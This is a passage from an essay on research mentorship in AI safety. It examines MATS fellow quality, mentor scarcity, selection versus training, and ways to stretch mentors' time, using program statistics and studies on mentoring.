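Kidd wrote that MATS had raised its bar with every program for four years. The critic was astonished by this and thought the typical fellow had obviously got worse over the last few cohorts. The critic said that half of the fellows could not explain why AI might threaten human survival, even at the end of the program. In the critic's view, recent fellows might be better machine learning researchers than earlier ones, but they would contribute less to the field.

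Kidd replied that MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, and that fellows' technical ability had risen on several measures, including mentors' ratings. He said the claim about half of the fellows was incorrect. The critic answered that the falling acceptance rate proved nothing, because a program that attracts more applicants also attracts more people who are good at looking like what it wants. The critic also suspected that mentors' ratings had risen because more of the mentors now wanted little besides machine learning skill.

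Kidd thought this last point was basically right. More and more mentors care mainly about whether a fellow can do research, and less about knowledge of AI safety strategy. He called this shift "a feature, not a bug," and added that even the mentors his critic admired seemed to put research ability first and to believe people can learn strategy and research taste on the job.

The critic agreed that people can often learn these on the job, but worried about recruiting fellows who don't seem to care much about the risk. The critic also thought that most MATS mentors who do good research don't necessarily know what matters most for the field. This is close to what Kahneman and Klein mean by fractionated expertise. If the critic is right, a fellow can work for an excellent researcher for years and pick up very little strategic judgment.

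Nobody in the discussion had good data on whether fellows had become better or worse. One person who attended the fourth and eighth MATS programs guessed that quality had gone down slightly, but also remembered more very weak participants in the fourth. This person found that some fellows in the eighth had hardly thought about existential risk, though most were very concerned about it. Kidd attributed the change to a shift from theoretical to experimental mentors.

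Selecting for research execution makes sense if Kahneman and Klein are right, because mentors have had the feedback they need to recognise it. The critic's certainty about who will contribute most to the field is harder to justify, since that takes years to find out. The drawback of Kidd's approach is that fellows who arrive without their own view of the risks have more reason to adopt their mentor's, and less knowledge to help them notice if the mentor is wrong.

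Another commenter, a MATS mentor, thought most projects at a recent poster session were fairly shallow and partly blamed incentives. Even if a mentor wants fellows to spend their time thinking, the fellows' careers benefit most from a project they can show employers. This mentor had begun choosing people who would be happy to think for the whole program without producing much.

### Written plans as a check

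MATS had already tried to make fellows think about why their work matters. Each of the 60 fellows in summer 2023 had to submit a research plan halfway through the research phase (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023). The plan had to set out a threat model (how AI could cause harm), a theory of change and a specific project. One staff member and seven alumni graded the plans, and MATS used the grades to help decide who got an extension.

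The average grade was 74 out of 100. Fellows lost the most points on the threat model and theory of change, and did better on the project itself. That would make sense if they had learned more about how to do their project than why to do it. But some fellows put little effort into the plan because they already had funding or did not want an extension, and some mentors told their fellows to give it low priority.

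In the same cohort, fellows who credited less of the program's value to their mentors tended to report more progress in developing a theory of change. Rocket and colleagues suggest that MATS staff and other parts of the program helped with this instead. The finding is self-reported, but it fits the critic's suspicion that mentors do not necessarily pass on strategic judgment.

MATS still usually asks fellows for a plan midway through the program, but a plan written that late can hide poor judgment as well as reveal it. By then, the fellow has spent weeks on a question her mentor may have chosen, and nobody expects her to conclude it was a mistake. Suppose MATS had assigned the junior researcher the flattery benchmark. She could write that flattery leads people to trust AI systems too much, that companies fix what they can measure, and that her benchmark would let them measure flattery. The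 plan reads well, and a grader might give it 80 points, even though her mentor would have rejected the project in a minute. Graders can also make the mistake Kahneman and Klein warn about, trusting a story because its parts fit together.

Still, the plan lets other people challenge her reasons. Her argument holds only if companies use the benchmark, models improve on it without just learning to pass it, and that improvement reduces misplaced trust in AI. If each step has a 50% chance given the ones before, the chance of all three is about 12%. A grader who knows that companies already have three such benchmarks can question the first step, and she can then look for evidence about it.

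MATS could make the plan a better test by asking for it before the project starts and having each fellow compare two projects, one of which she will have to give up. She could also write down what result would make her stop, and by when. For the monitoring project, she might commit to dropping it if, after four weeks, the monitor does no better with the written reasoning than without it, even on the original model. Someone could check in week five whether she kept that commitment. A grader from outside her mentor's area would also help, since her mentor probably shares her assumptions.

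Kahneman and Klein recommend the premortem, a quick exercise Klein developed for teams about to commit to a plan. The team imagines that the project has been a disaster, and everyone takes two minutes to write down why. They then read out their reasons in turn, starting with the leader. People tend to find more problems when they treat the failure as certain, and those with doubts do not have to be the first to raise them.

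Before they settle on a project, a mentor and his fellows could take ten minutes to write down their doubts about it, with no one speaking until everyone has finished. That way, what the mentor says can't influence the junior researcher's list. If she wrote that models may learn to write misleading reasoning and he wrote only that the experiments may take too long, they could discuss the difference before she spends three months on the project.

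## What follows when few senior researchers can mentor

Most ways of learning from mentors without simply copying them take up the mentors' time. Mentors have to explain their judgments, discuss the ones the junior researcher failed to predict, and listen to doubts about their favourite projects. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about whom they want to hire and what stops them. A shortage of people who can supervise was one of the main obstacles.

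### What employers told MATS

Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors well, so an organisation may be unable to grow even when it has the money. It then hires people who need almost no supervision, usually experienced researchers who can set their own agenda. A junior researcher who needs two more years of guidance to work that independently is unlikely to get it there.

Employers also rely heavily on references. They learn more from a strong recommendation by a colleague they trust than from interviews, credentials or even publications. A junior researcher who could get all of her research taste from written guides would therefore still need a mentor to vouch for it.

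Employers told MATS that they struggle to distinguish independent researchers from people who work well only under close supervision. A three-month fellowship often doesn't give them enough evidence to tell. Suppose the junior researcher publishes a good paper on the monitoring project, including the test in which the monitor sees only the model's actions. No reader can tell that her mentor suggested that test. Employers wanted to assess candidates over longer periods, though some also suggested four-week trials so they could assess four or five times as many people. They would also value a structured evaluation from the mentor, with separate ratings for qualities such as research taste and independence.

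John Teichman conducted all the interviews and summarised his impressions, and MATS chose the organisations. MATS has an interest in the conclusion, since it runs a mentorship program and asked for donations in the same post. When a reader asked how well the previous edition, from 2024, had held up, the reply was that MATS had not expressly checked. The interviews are informed opinion, so they are worth comparing with MATS's own figures.

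### Mentors, hours, money or jobs?

| Cohort | Applicants | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor | Mentor's time per fellow each week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 461 | 60 | 15 | 4 | Often 1–2 hours |
| Winter 2023–24 | 429 | 63 | 20–23 | About 3 | Median 2 hours, average 3 |
| Summer 2026 | About 2,200 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 | At least 1 hour |

The winter 2023–24 figure is a range because Rocket and colleagues give a total of 20 mentors but list 23 names. MATS reports that a 2025 cohort, between the second and third of these programs, had 98 fellows. MATS has since moved to three fellowships a year, and its first autumn cohort started on 28 September 2026.

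Since winter 2023–24, the numbers of MATS applicants and mentors have both grown about fivefold, while the number of fellows has doubled. If MATS were simply short of mentors, it should have given each new mentor three or four fellows.

However, the number of mentors is a poor guide to how much time they have. In winter 2023–24, 63 fellows received an average of three hours a week each, or 189 hours a week in total. That is eight or nine hours per mentor, though less if one meeting served several fellows. In summer 2026, the same average would have required only 3.6 hours a week from each mentor. Some projects that summer also had several mentors. MATS seems to have found many more researchers who can spare a few hours a week, but not many more who can spare a whole day.

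The total also includes people who would not teach alignment research. The mentors that MATS lists for autumn 2026 include specialists in pathogen transmission and protein chemistry, and the head of the forecasting site Metaculus.

Money used to be a tighter limit than it seems to be now. In winter 2023–24, most mentors got fewer fellows than they had asked for because MATS could not pay for more. Cutting the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour allowed it to afford about 18 more. But mentors' time was scarce even then. Another fellow would have left 95% of them with less time for their own projects and 20% with less time for their other fellows. Rocket and colleagues report that in summer 2023, one mentor accepted nobody because no applicant met the required standard.

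If jobs were the main shortage, many MATS alumni should be unable to find work in the field. MATS reports that 75% of those who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. It earlier reported 80%, but it may have counted differently. MATS also picks people who are likely to find jobs, so we can infer little from this figure about the applicants it rejected.

Interviewees told MATS that internal limits on staff numbers had stopped some large organisations from hiring even when they clearly had the capacity. Elsewhere, junior jobs are scarce because there are too few supervisors. A program that trains more fellows without training more supervisors might just leave people waiting for jobs instead of places in the program.

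### How fast can mentors multiply?

Programs hope that some of their fellows will become mentors. In a simple model, the number of mentors next year equals the number this year, minus those who leave, plus the past fellows who are now ready to mentor.

Suppose, as an illustration, that a field has 20 mentors who each take three fellows a year, and that 5% of fellows eventually become mentors. Each cohort of 60 fellows then produces three new mentors, after perhaps four years. Once these new mentors start to arrive, the field gains one mentor a year if two leave annually, and loses one a year if four leave.

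The result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption changed | New mentors a year | Net change if two leave |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | +1 |
| 10% of fellows become mentors | 6 | +4 |
| Three cohorts a year | 9 | +7 |
| Six fellows per mentor | 6 | +4 |
| Six fellows per mentor, but only 2% become mentors | 2.4 | +0.4 |

In the last row, the mentors do twice as much work but produce fewer new mentors than before, because each fellow learns less. The delay also matters, because a new program that loses 10% of its mentors each year will have only 13 of the original 20 left when the first fellows are ready to replace them.

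MATS's actual numbers are very different from this. It grew from 15 mentors in summer 2023 to 100 in summer 2026, or almost 90% a year. By early 2026, it had trained 446 fellows, and 5% of them would be 22 people. Some alumni do mentor, such as Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research. But unless much more than 5% of alumni become mentors, most of the new mentors came from elsewhere.

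Departures were also much higher than 10%. Only six of the 15 mentors from summer 2023 appear on the list for the following winter. Some of the other nine may have been busy or mentoring in another program, and they could return later. MATS replaced them with 16 people who had never mentored for the program.

Recruiting from outside is therefore much faster than waiting for fellows to become senior, but it draws on the same senior researchers employers say they lack. An hour one of them spends with a MATS fellow usually takes time from their own projects, and it could easily take time from junior colleagues.

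### What each generation loses and adds

More mentors are useful only if they have something worth teaching. If each generation picks up 80% of its mentors' judgment and adds nothing, the third generation has 64% of what the first had, and the fourth has about 51%. If each generation picks up 95%, the fourth still has about 86%. These numbers are again an illustration, since nobody has measured how much judgment passes from one person to another.

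The assumption that people add nothing to what they learn from mentors is probably too pessimistic. Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Exaptation*, point out that exceptional mentees often leave their mentor's path and sometimes outperform the mentor. Suppose the first generation's judgment scores 100 points, and each later generation keeps 80% of its mentors' score and gains 10 points from its own projects. The scores are then 100, 90, 82 and about 76, eventually settling at 50. If each generation gains 20 points instead of 10, the score stays at 100.

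How much a new researcher learns alone therefore matters as much as the quality of the teaching. A program that trains fellows quickly and makes them mentors a year later gives them little time to learn from how their projects turned out, so they would mostly pass on what their own mentors told them. Losing some of that advice could be an improvement if the lost part was wrong.

### When a few mentors train most of the fellows

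Even in a field with many mentors, researchers can learn their judgment mostly from very few of them. For example, if five of 45 mentors each train 12% of fellows and the other 40 each train 1%, those five train 60% of all fellows. The number of equally busy mentors that would give the same diversity is one divided by the sum of the squared shares, or about 13 in this example.

The five busy mentors contribute 5 × 0.12² = 0.072, and the other 40 contribute 40 × 0.01² = 0.004. These sum to 0.076, and one divided by 0.076 is about 13. By this measure, the field has about 13 mentors, although 45 people do some mentoring.

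The figure would be about 8 if the five trained 80% of the fellows, and about 24 if they trained 40%. The calculation also assumes that all 45 mentors think differently. If the five share the same views about which problems matter, they count as one mentor with a 60% share, and the figure drops to less than 3.

MATS is less concentrated than this, though its mentors' shares are far from equal. Neel Nanda took ten of the 63 fellows in winter 2023–24, or 16%, when an equal share would have been about 5%. Just over half of that program's final presentations were about interpretability, his field. Rocket and colleagues said they wanted to reduce this dominance. They also worried about accidentally steering the whole field, because MATS trained about 60 people when, by their estimate, AI safety had around 500 technical researchers.

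When money was short, MATS sometimes had to choose between giving an experienced mentor an eighth fellow and giving a new mentor a first one. Rocket and colleagues thought the new mentor could be the better choice. The new mentor's fellow might learn less, but the field would gain another source of judgment and another person with mentoring experience.

### Selecting people or training them

Employers who can't train juniors look for people who already have every skill they need. *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling* (Wentworth, 2021) argues that this works badly for the hardest problems, because each extra skill multiplies the work of finding someone but only adds to the work of training them. Wentworth gave the same reason for his apprentice experiment.

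He measures selection in bits. A test that half of all people pass provides one bit, so finding someone who passes ten such independent tests takes about 2¹⁰, or 1,024, candidates. Each extra bit doubles the number of candidates needed. Testing everyone on Earth would provide only about 33 bits.

MATS's applications show how little selection a larger pool adds. The program had 7.7 applicants per fellow in summer 2023, or 2.9 bits of selection, and about 18 per fellow in summer 2026, or 4.2 bits. Almost 1,750 more applicants added only about 1.3 bits, partly because MATS also admitted twice as many fellows.

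The exponential growth depends on the skills being independent. Wentworth knows they aren't, but he thinks the growth would stop only if the correlation rose rapidly as skills were added. It seems the growth could stop without such a rise, judging by a simple model in which scores follow a bell curve and every pair of skills has the same correlation.

| Correlation between any two skills | Candidates needed to find one who is above the median in ten skills |
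|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 |
| 0.2 | About 54 |
| 0.5 | 11 |

To prove the last row, suppose each person draws eleven random numbers, one for each skill and one for a general handicap, and each skill score is that skill's number minus the handicap. Any two scores have a correlation of 0.5. A person is above the median in all ten skills only if the handicap is the smallest of the eleven numbers, which happens one time in 11.

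Finding someone in the top tenth on all ten skills would take ten billion candidates if the skills were independent, but only about 600 if they had a correlation of 0.5. If research skills mostly go together, employers can find people who are excellent even by this higher standard without searching the whole world.

However, research taste may not correlate with other abilities. In MATS's 2026 applications, scores on the research-taste test had almost no correlation with the general application score. This could be partly because the applicants had already passed a first round, which can hide a link between two abilities. But if taste is nearly independent of technical skill, Wentworth's argument still holds for anyone who wants both.

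Commenters on the essay added that when applicants know what an employer wants, they study it, so the right combination of skills becomes more common than chance would predict. They also argued that testing huge numbers of people favours those who are best at gaming the tests. Wentworth agreed that this is a major reason not to rely on heavy selection.

His comparison also leaves out who does the work. Staff can score 1,000 coding tests automatically, while a mentor can train only a few people at a time. Suppose testing 1,000 candidates takes 1,000 hours of staff time and training one person takes 500 hours of mentor time. A program with plenty of staff and few mentors might sensibly choose the tests, even though training scales better in theory.

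Wentworth says that most institutions don't know how to train people. He explains that they need a test to find out whether training works, and once they have one, using it to select people is usually cheaper than training them. Nobody has a good test for problem choice, so employers can neither check their training nor select reliably. This helps explain why they fall back on references.

In a later review of the essay, one reader suggested selecting for the quality that is hardest to teach and training people in the rest. Wentworth's critics and supporters might both accept this compromise. If people can learn taste only through long contact with a mentor, a program should select for taste and teach programming. If they can learn it from written reasons and practice, selecting for persistence or originality may be better.

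### Ways to stretch a mentor's time

Programs and research groups have several ways to train more people with the same number of mentors.

| Response | What it saves | What it may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Larger groups | The need for more mentors | Attention for each person |
| Research managers | The mentor's time on planning and progress | Little, if they don't replace research advice |
| Peer teams | Waiting for the mentor's comments | An experienced view |
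| Layered apprenticeship | The mentor's time with beginners | Some judgment at every layer |
| Recent fellows as mentors | Years of waiting for new mentors | Experience of how projects turn out |
| AI advisers | Human time on routine questions | A check on errors that a beginner can't see |

There is little good evidence on which ways of improving mentoring are effective. WCER's *UW–Madison Study Shows Training in Culturally Aware Mentoring Creates Lasting Change* mentions a review of 109 studies of attempts to improve mentoring, published between 2002 and 2022. Only six of the studies (5.5%) assigned people at random.

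#### Larger groups

The best data are on group size. Xing, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups*, traced the careers of 309,654 scientists in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. They measured a trainee's group size by counting everyone who finished training with the same mentor within five years of the trainee. For each year, they compared trainees from the largest quarter of groups with those from the smallest quarter.

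A trainee "survived" if they trained at least one person within 25 years. Trainees from large groups survived much less often. In physics in 1990, the survival rate was 33% for large groups and 61% for small ones, according to Physics World's *Early-career researchers in large research groups are more likely to leave academia*. The final version of the study, *Academic mentees thrive in big groups, but survive in small groups* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2025), used a larger dataset. Slashdot's *Study Reveals Lab Size Impacts PhD Students' Academic Careers* reports that the survival rate for large groups was 38–48% lower between the 1980s and 1995.

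Among those who survived, however, trainees from large groups trained more people, received more citations, and more often became top-cited scientists than trainees from small groups. When Xing and colleagues counted everyone, trainees from small groups still did better on average, except that in chemistry they did not train more people. A study of only successful scientists would miss this and conclude that large groups are better.

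This definition of survival is almost the same as the share of fellows who become mentors in the growth model. If a mentor trains three people and 61% of them become mentors, he produces 1.8 new mentors. If he trains six and the share falls to 33%, he produces 2.0. He has spent more time in total, or given each person less, for almost no gain. The study compared very small groups with very large ones, so it does not show that doubling a group has exactly this effect.

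Xing and colleagues think that trainees in large groups compete for their mentor's attention. Two of their findings support this. Trainees whose mentors published more were less likely to stay in academia, and in large groups, but not small ones, those who stayed had written more papers with their mentor during training than those who left. But mentors may also choose to write papers with the trainees who already seem most likely to succeed.

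The result remained after the researchers matched trainees on measures such as early publications and the mentor's record. However, the researchers could not match trainees on ambition, and they counted people who left a university for a good industry job as dropouts. Many of the most sought-after alignment research jobs are at companies, so a similar study of alignment would need a different definition of survival.

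A large group can keep its mentors' workloads manageable by having several of them. NERDS (2025), a Copenhagen research group where two of the study's co-authors have worked, is fairly large, but none of its several mentors is too busy. The largest shared stream at MATS has a similar structure. Each project has one primary mentor who makes the main decisions, and other mentors can join its meetings and give feedback. A fellow there can also hear two experienced researchers disagree, which helps if she wants to avoid copying either of them.

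#### Research managers

MATS introduced research managers after a trial with Ethan Perez's fellows in autumn 2023. Each week, a staff member asked every fellow how the project was going, what was holding it up, and whether they needed more computing power or had feedback for Perez. The research manager then summarised the answers for him. Perez said the notes provided almost all of the value of his individual check-ins.

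In winter 2023–24, fellows and mentors both rated the help they got from research managers.

| Measure | Fellows | Mentors |
|---|---|---|
| Would recommend a research manager, out of 10 (average) | 7.9 | 7.7 |
| Cash they would have accepted instead (median) | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Increase in what they accomplished (median) | 10% | 10% |
| Productive hours gained over ten weeks (median) | 10 | 4 |

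The typical mentor's gain of four hours over ten weeks is 24 minutes a week. At that rate, five mentors together would gain two hours a week, enough to give one more fellow the median amount of attention. Research managers may improve a program, but they don't seem to free up enough of mentors' time to make it much larger.

They mostly provided help that fellows would otherwise have gone without. When Rocket and colleagues asked mentors whether they would have spent the extra time themselves, 57% said "probably not". One mentor was glad to hear about problems a fellow hadn't mentioned in meetings. Fellows can be reluctant to admit difficulties to the person who decides whether to support their extension application.

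Research managers are less able to supply research taste. In the same survey, 40% of mentors who had a research manager suggested that the manager could use more research experience. The weekly questions also wouldn't have revealed that the junior researcher in an earlier example left forty transcripts out of her analysis, because she didn't see the omission as a problem.

Research managers could learn to ask better questions without becoming leading researchers. In *The Research Guide*, Samsonau and Pearce (2026) propose a new profession of research guides, who would use cognitive apprenticeship to teach research to school pupils, undergraduates and interested adults. They compare the job to coaching a school sports team, which doesn't require having competed at the highest level.

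If research managers had this training, they could ask what else might explain a result before the fellow takes it to her mentor. But Samsonau and Pearce would keep the PhD supervisor, because they think people who commit to professional research still need an intensive apprenticeship with a master. Their proposal would therefore save mentors' time mainly by preparing people better before they arrive.

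#### Peers, layers and recent fellows

Teams such as Wentworth's groups of three let fellows correct each other, and many MATS alumni valued their peers even more than their mentors. One fellow in summer 2023 said that talking to the others all day gave quick feedback on what would fail, what to read and what seemed unimportant, and guessed that this had improved their progress "perhaps by a factor of 3". Peers can catch a missing baseline within an hour, but they have no more experience of how projects turn out than the fellow they are helping, and they may all have read the same guides.

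In a layered apprenticeship, beginners learn mostly from people slightly ahead of them, who learn from people further ahead, and so on up to the master. Suppose a mentor spends two hours a week with each of three experienced fellows, and each fellow does the same for three beginners. The mentor then reaches 12 people in six hours a week, instead of the 24 it would take to meet with each of them directly.

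The middle layer also has an advantage over the mentor, because people who were beginners a year ago remember what confused them. At MATS, fellows in the extension could fill this role. Mentoring would slow their own research, as it does for senior mentors.

Suppose a mentor teaches experienced fellows, who then teach beginners. If each step passes on 80% of the mentor's judgment, the beginners get 64% of it. To lose less, they need to see some of the mentor's work directly. They could listen to the mentor's meetings with the experienced fellows, or read a shared log in which the mentor explains why a project was stopped. Open-source software works partly like this, since anyone can read the code and the discussions behind it. But its maintainers often feel overwhelmed by requests from newcomers, so a mentor should probably let beginners watch freely but send most of their questions to the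 experienced fellows first.

MATS already has something similar in its stream at the Alignment Research Center. Fellows there spend about a quarter of their time collaborating with other researchers or learning about their work, in addition to meeting their official mentor.

Promoting recent fellows to full mentors goes further, shortening the delay in the growth model and spreading fellows more evenly among mentors. Mentoring also improves with practice, and mentors in winter 2023–24 estimated that the program had made them 18% better at it. The risk is greatest for problem choice, because a fellow who finished last year has had hundreds of corrections to her tactical taste but may have seen the outcome of only one or two projects. She could supervise experiments on a question that a senior researcher has approved, and choose more of the questions herself as she sees how her own projects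 turn out.

#### AI advisers

An AI adviser could give every junior researcher as much time as she wanted, at any hour. AI probably already saves mentors time on many technical questions. Advising researchers on which problems to choose is harder, since even the best model Baig and colleagues tested was worse than other researchers at predicting which proposals a researcher would strongly prefer.

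The people MATS interviewed also noticed that senior engineers got much more out of AI coding tools than junior engineers, because the seniors could tell when the code was badly designed and ask for changes. Juniors often accepted the code as it was, and someone later had to rewrite it. Research advice from AI could easily have the same problem. If a model suggests testing the monitor on two more models, an experienced researcher will notice that this wouldn't explain the drop in performance, while a junior researcher may spend two weeks on it.

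AI may also remove some of the jobs in which people develop taste. The interviewees expected that demand for junior researchers who carry out experiments would fall within two to five years, while research taste and strategic judgment would become more valuable. Organisations would then have fewer positions in which people could develop good judgment, even as they wanted to hire more people who had it.

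### Who should get the mentor's time

Suppose a mentor has six hours a week for a ten-week program, or 60 hours in total. He could give three fellows 20 hours each or twelve fellows five hours each.

A senior researcher with 60 hours for mentoring could give three fellows 20 hours each or twelve fellows five hours each. If taste passes only through close contact, and nobody learns much in less than 20 hours, he should take three, because twelve would learn almost nothing from him. But the first few hours may be the most useful. If five hours bring half the benefit of 20, taking twelve fellows produces twice the total benefit of taking three.

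Mentors should also choose different fellows in the two cases. If only close contact works, a mentor should choose fellows who are likely to become mentors themselves, and work with them for a year or more if possible. If one of them left, the field would also lose everyone they might have taught. Programs should also spread these fellows among mentors who disagree with each other, even if most applicants want to work with the same famous person, because a view that nobody learns would be lost.

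MATS's early admissions policy is a fairly good example of what happens when mentors are scarce. Rocket and colleagues wrote that they would rather reject a strong applicant than admit a weak one, because mentor time was so limited. They also believed that a few exceptional people would account for most of the program's impact.

If people can learn taste in other ways, the strongest applicants may need a mentor least. Suppose one applicant would choose a good problem 50% of the time alone and 60% with a mentor, while another would do so 20% of the time alone and 45% with a mentor. The first is better either way, but the second gains more than twice as much. The mentor should still pick the first if her projects are likely to matter three times as much. Otherwise, he could give the first applicant his written reasons and some money for research, and spend his hours on the second.

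He should also spend some of those hours writing. If he uses ten of his 60 hours to explain why he turned down his last twenty project ideas, he can offer only ten of the twelve places, but anyone can read the explanation, including applicants who live far from Berkeley and London. Those ten hours are wasted if research taste can be taught only through close contact.

Most juniors would still need someone to vouch for them, even if they could learn everything from documents. A mentor could help more of them by judging a short piece of supervised work from each, similar to the four-week trials some employers suggested. This would take far less time than teaching, though a four-week trial shows little about how someone chooses problems.

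Programs do not know which case they are in, but the trial suggested earlier, which would randomly assign fellows to two or four hours of mentoring a week, would help them find out. If fellows with two hours chose their next problems as well as those with four, MATS could mentor twice as many people with the same mentor time.
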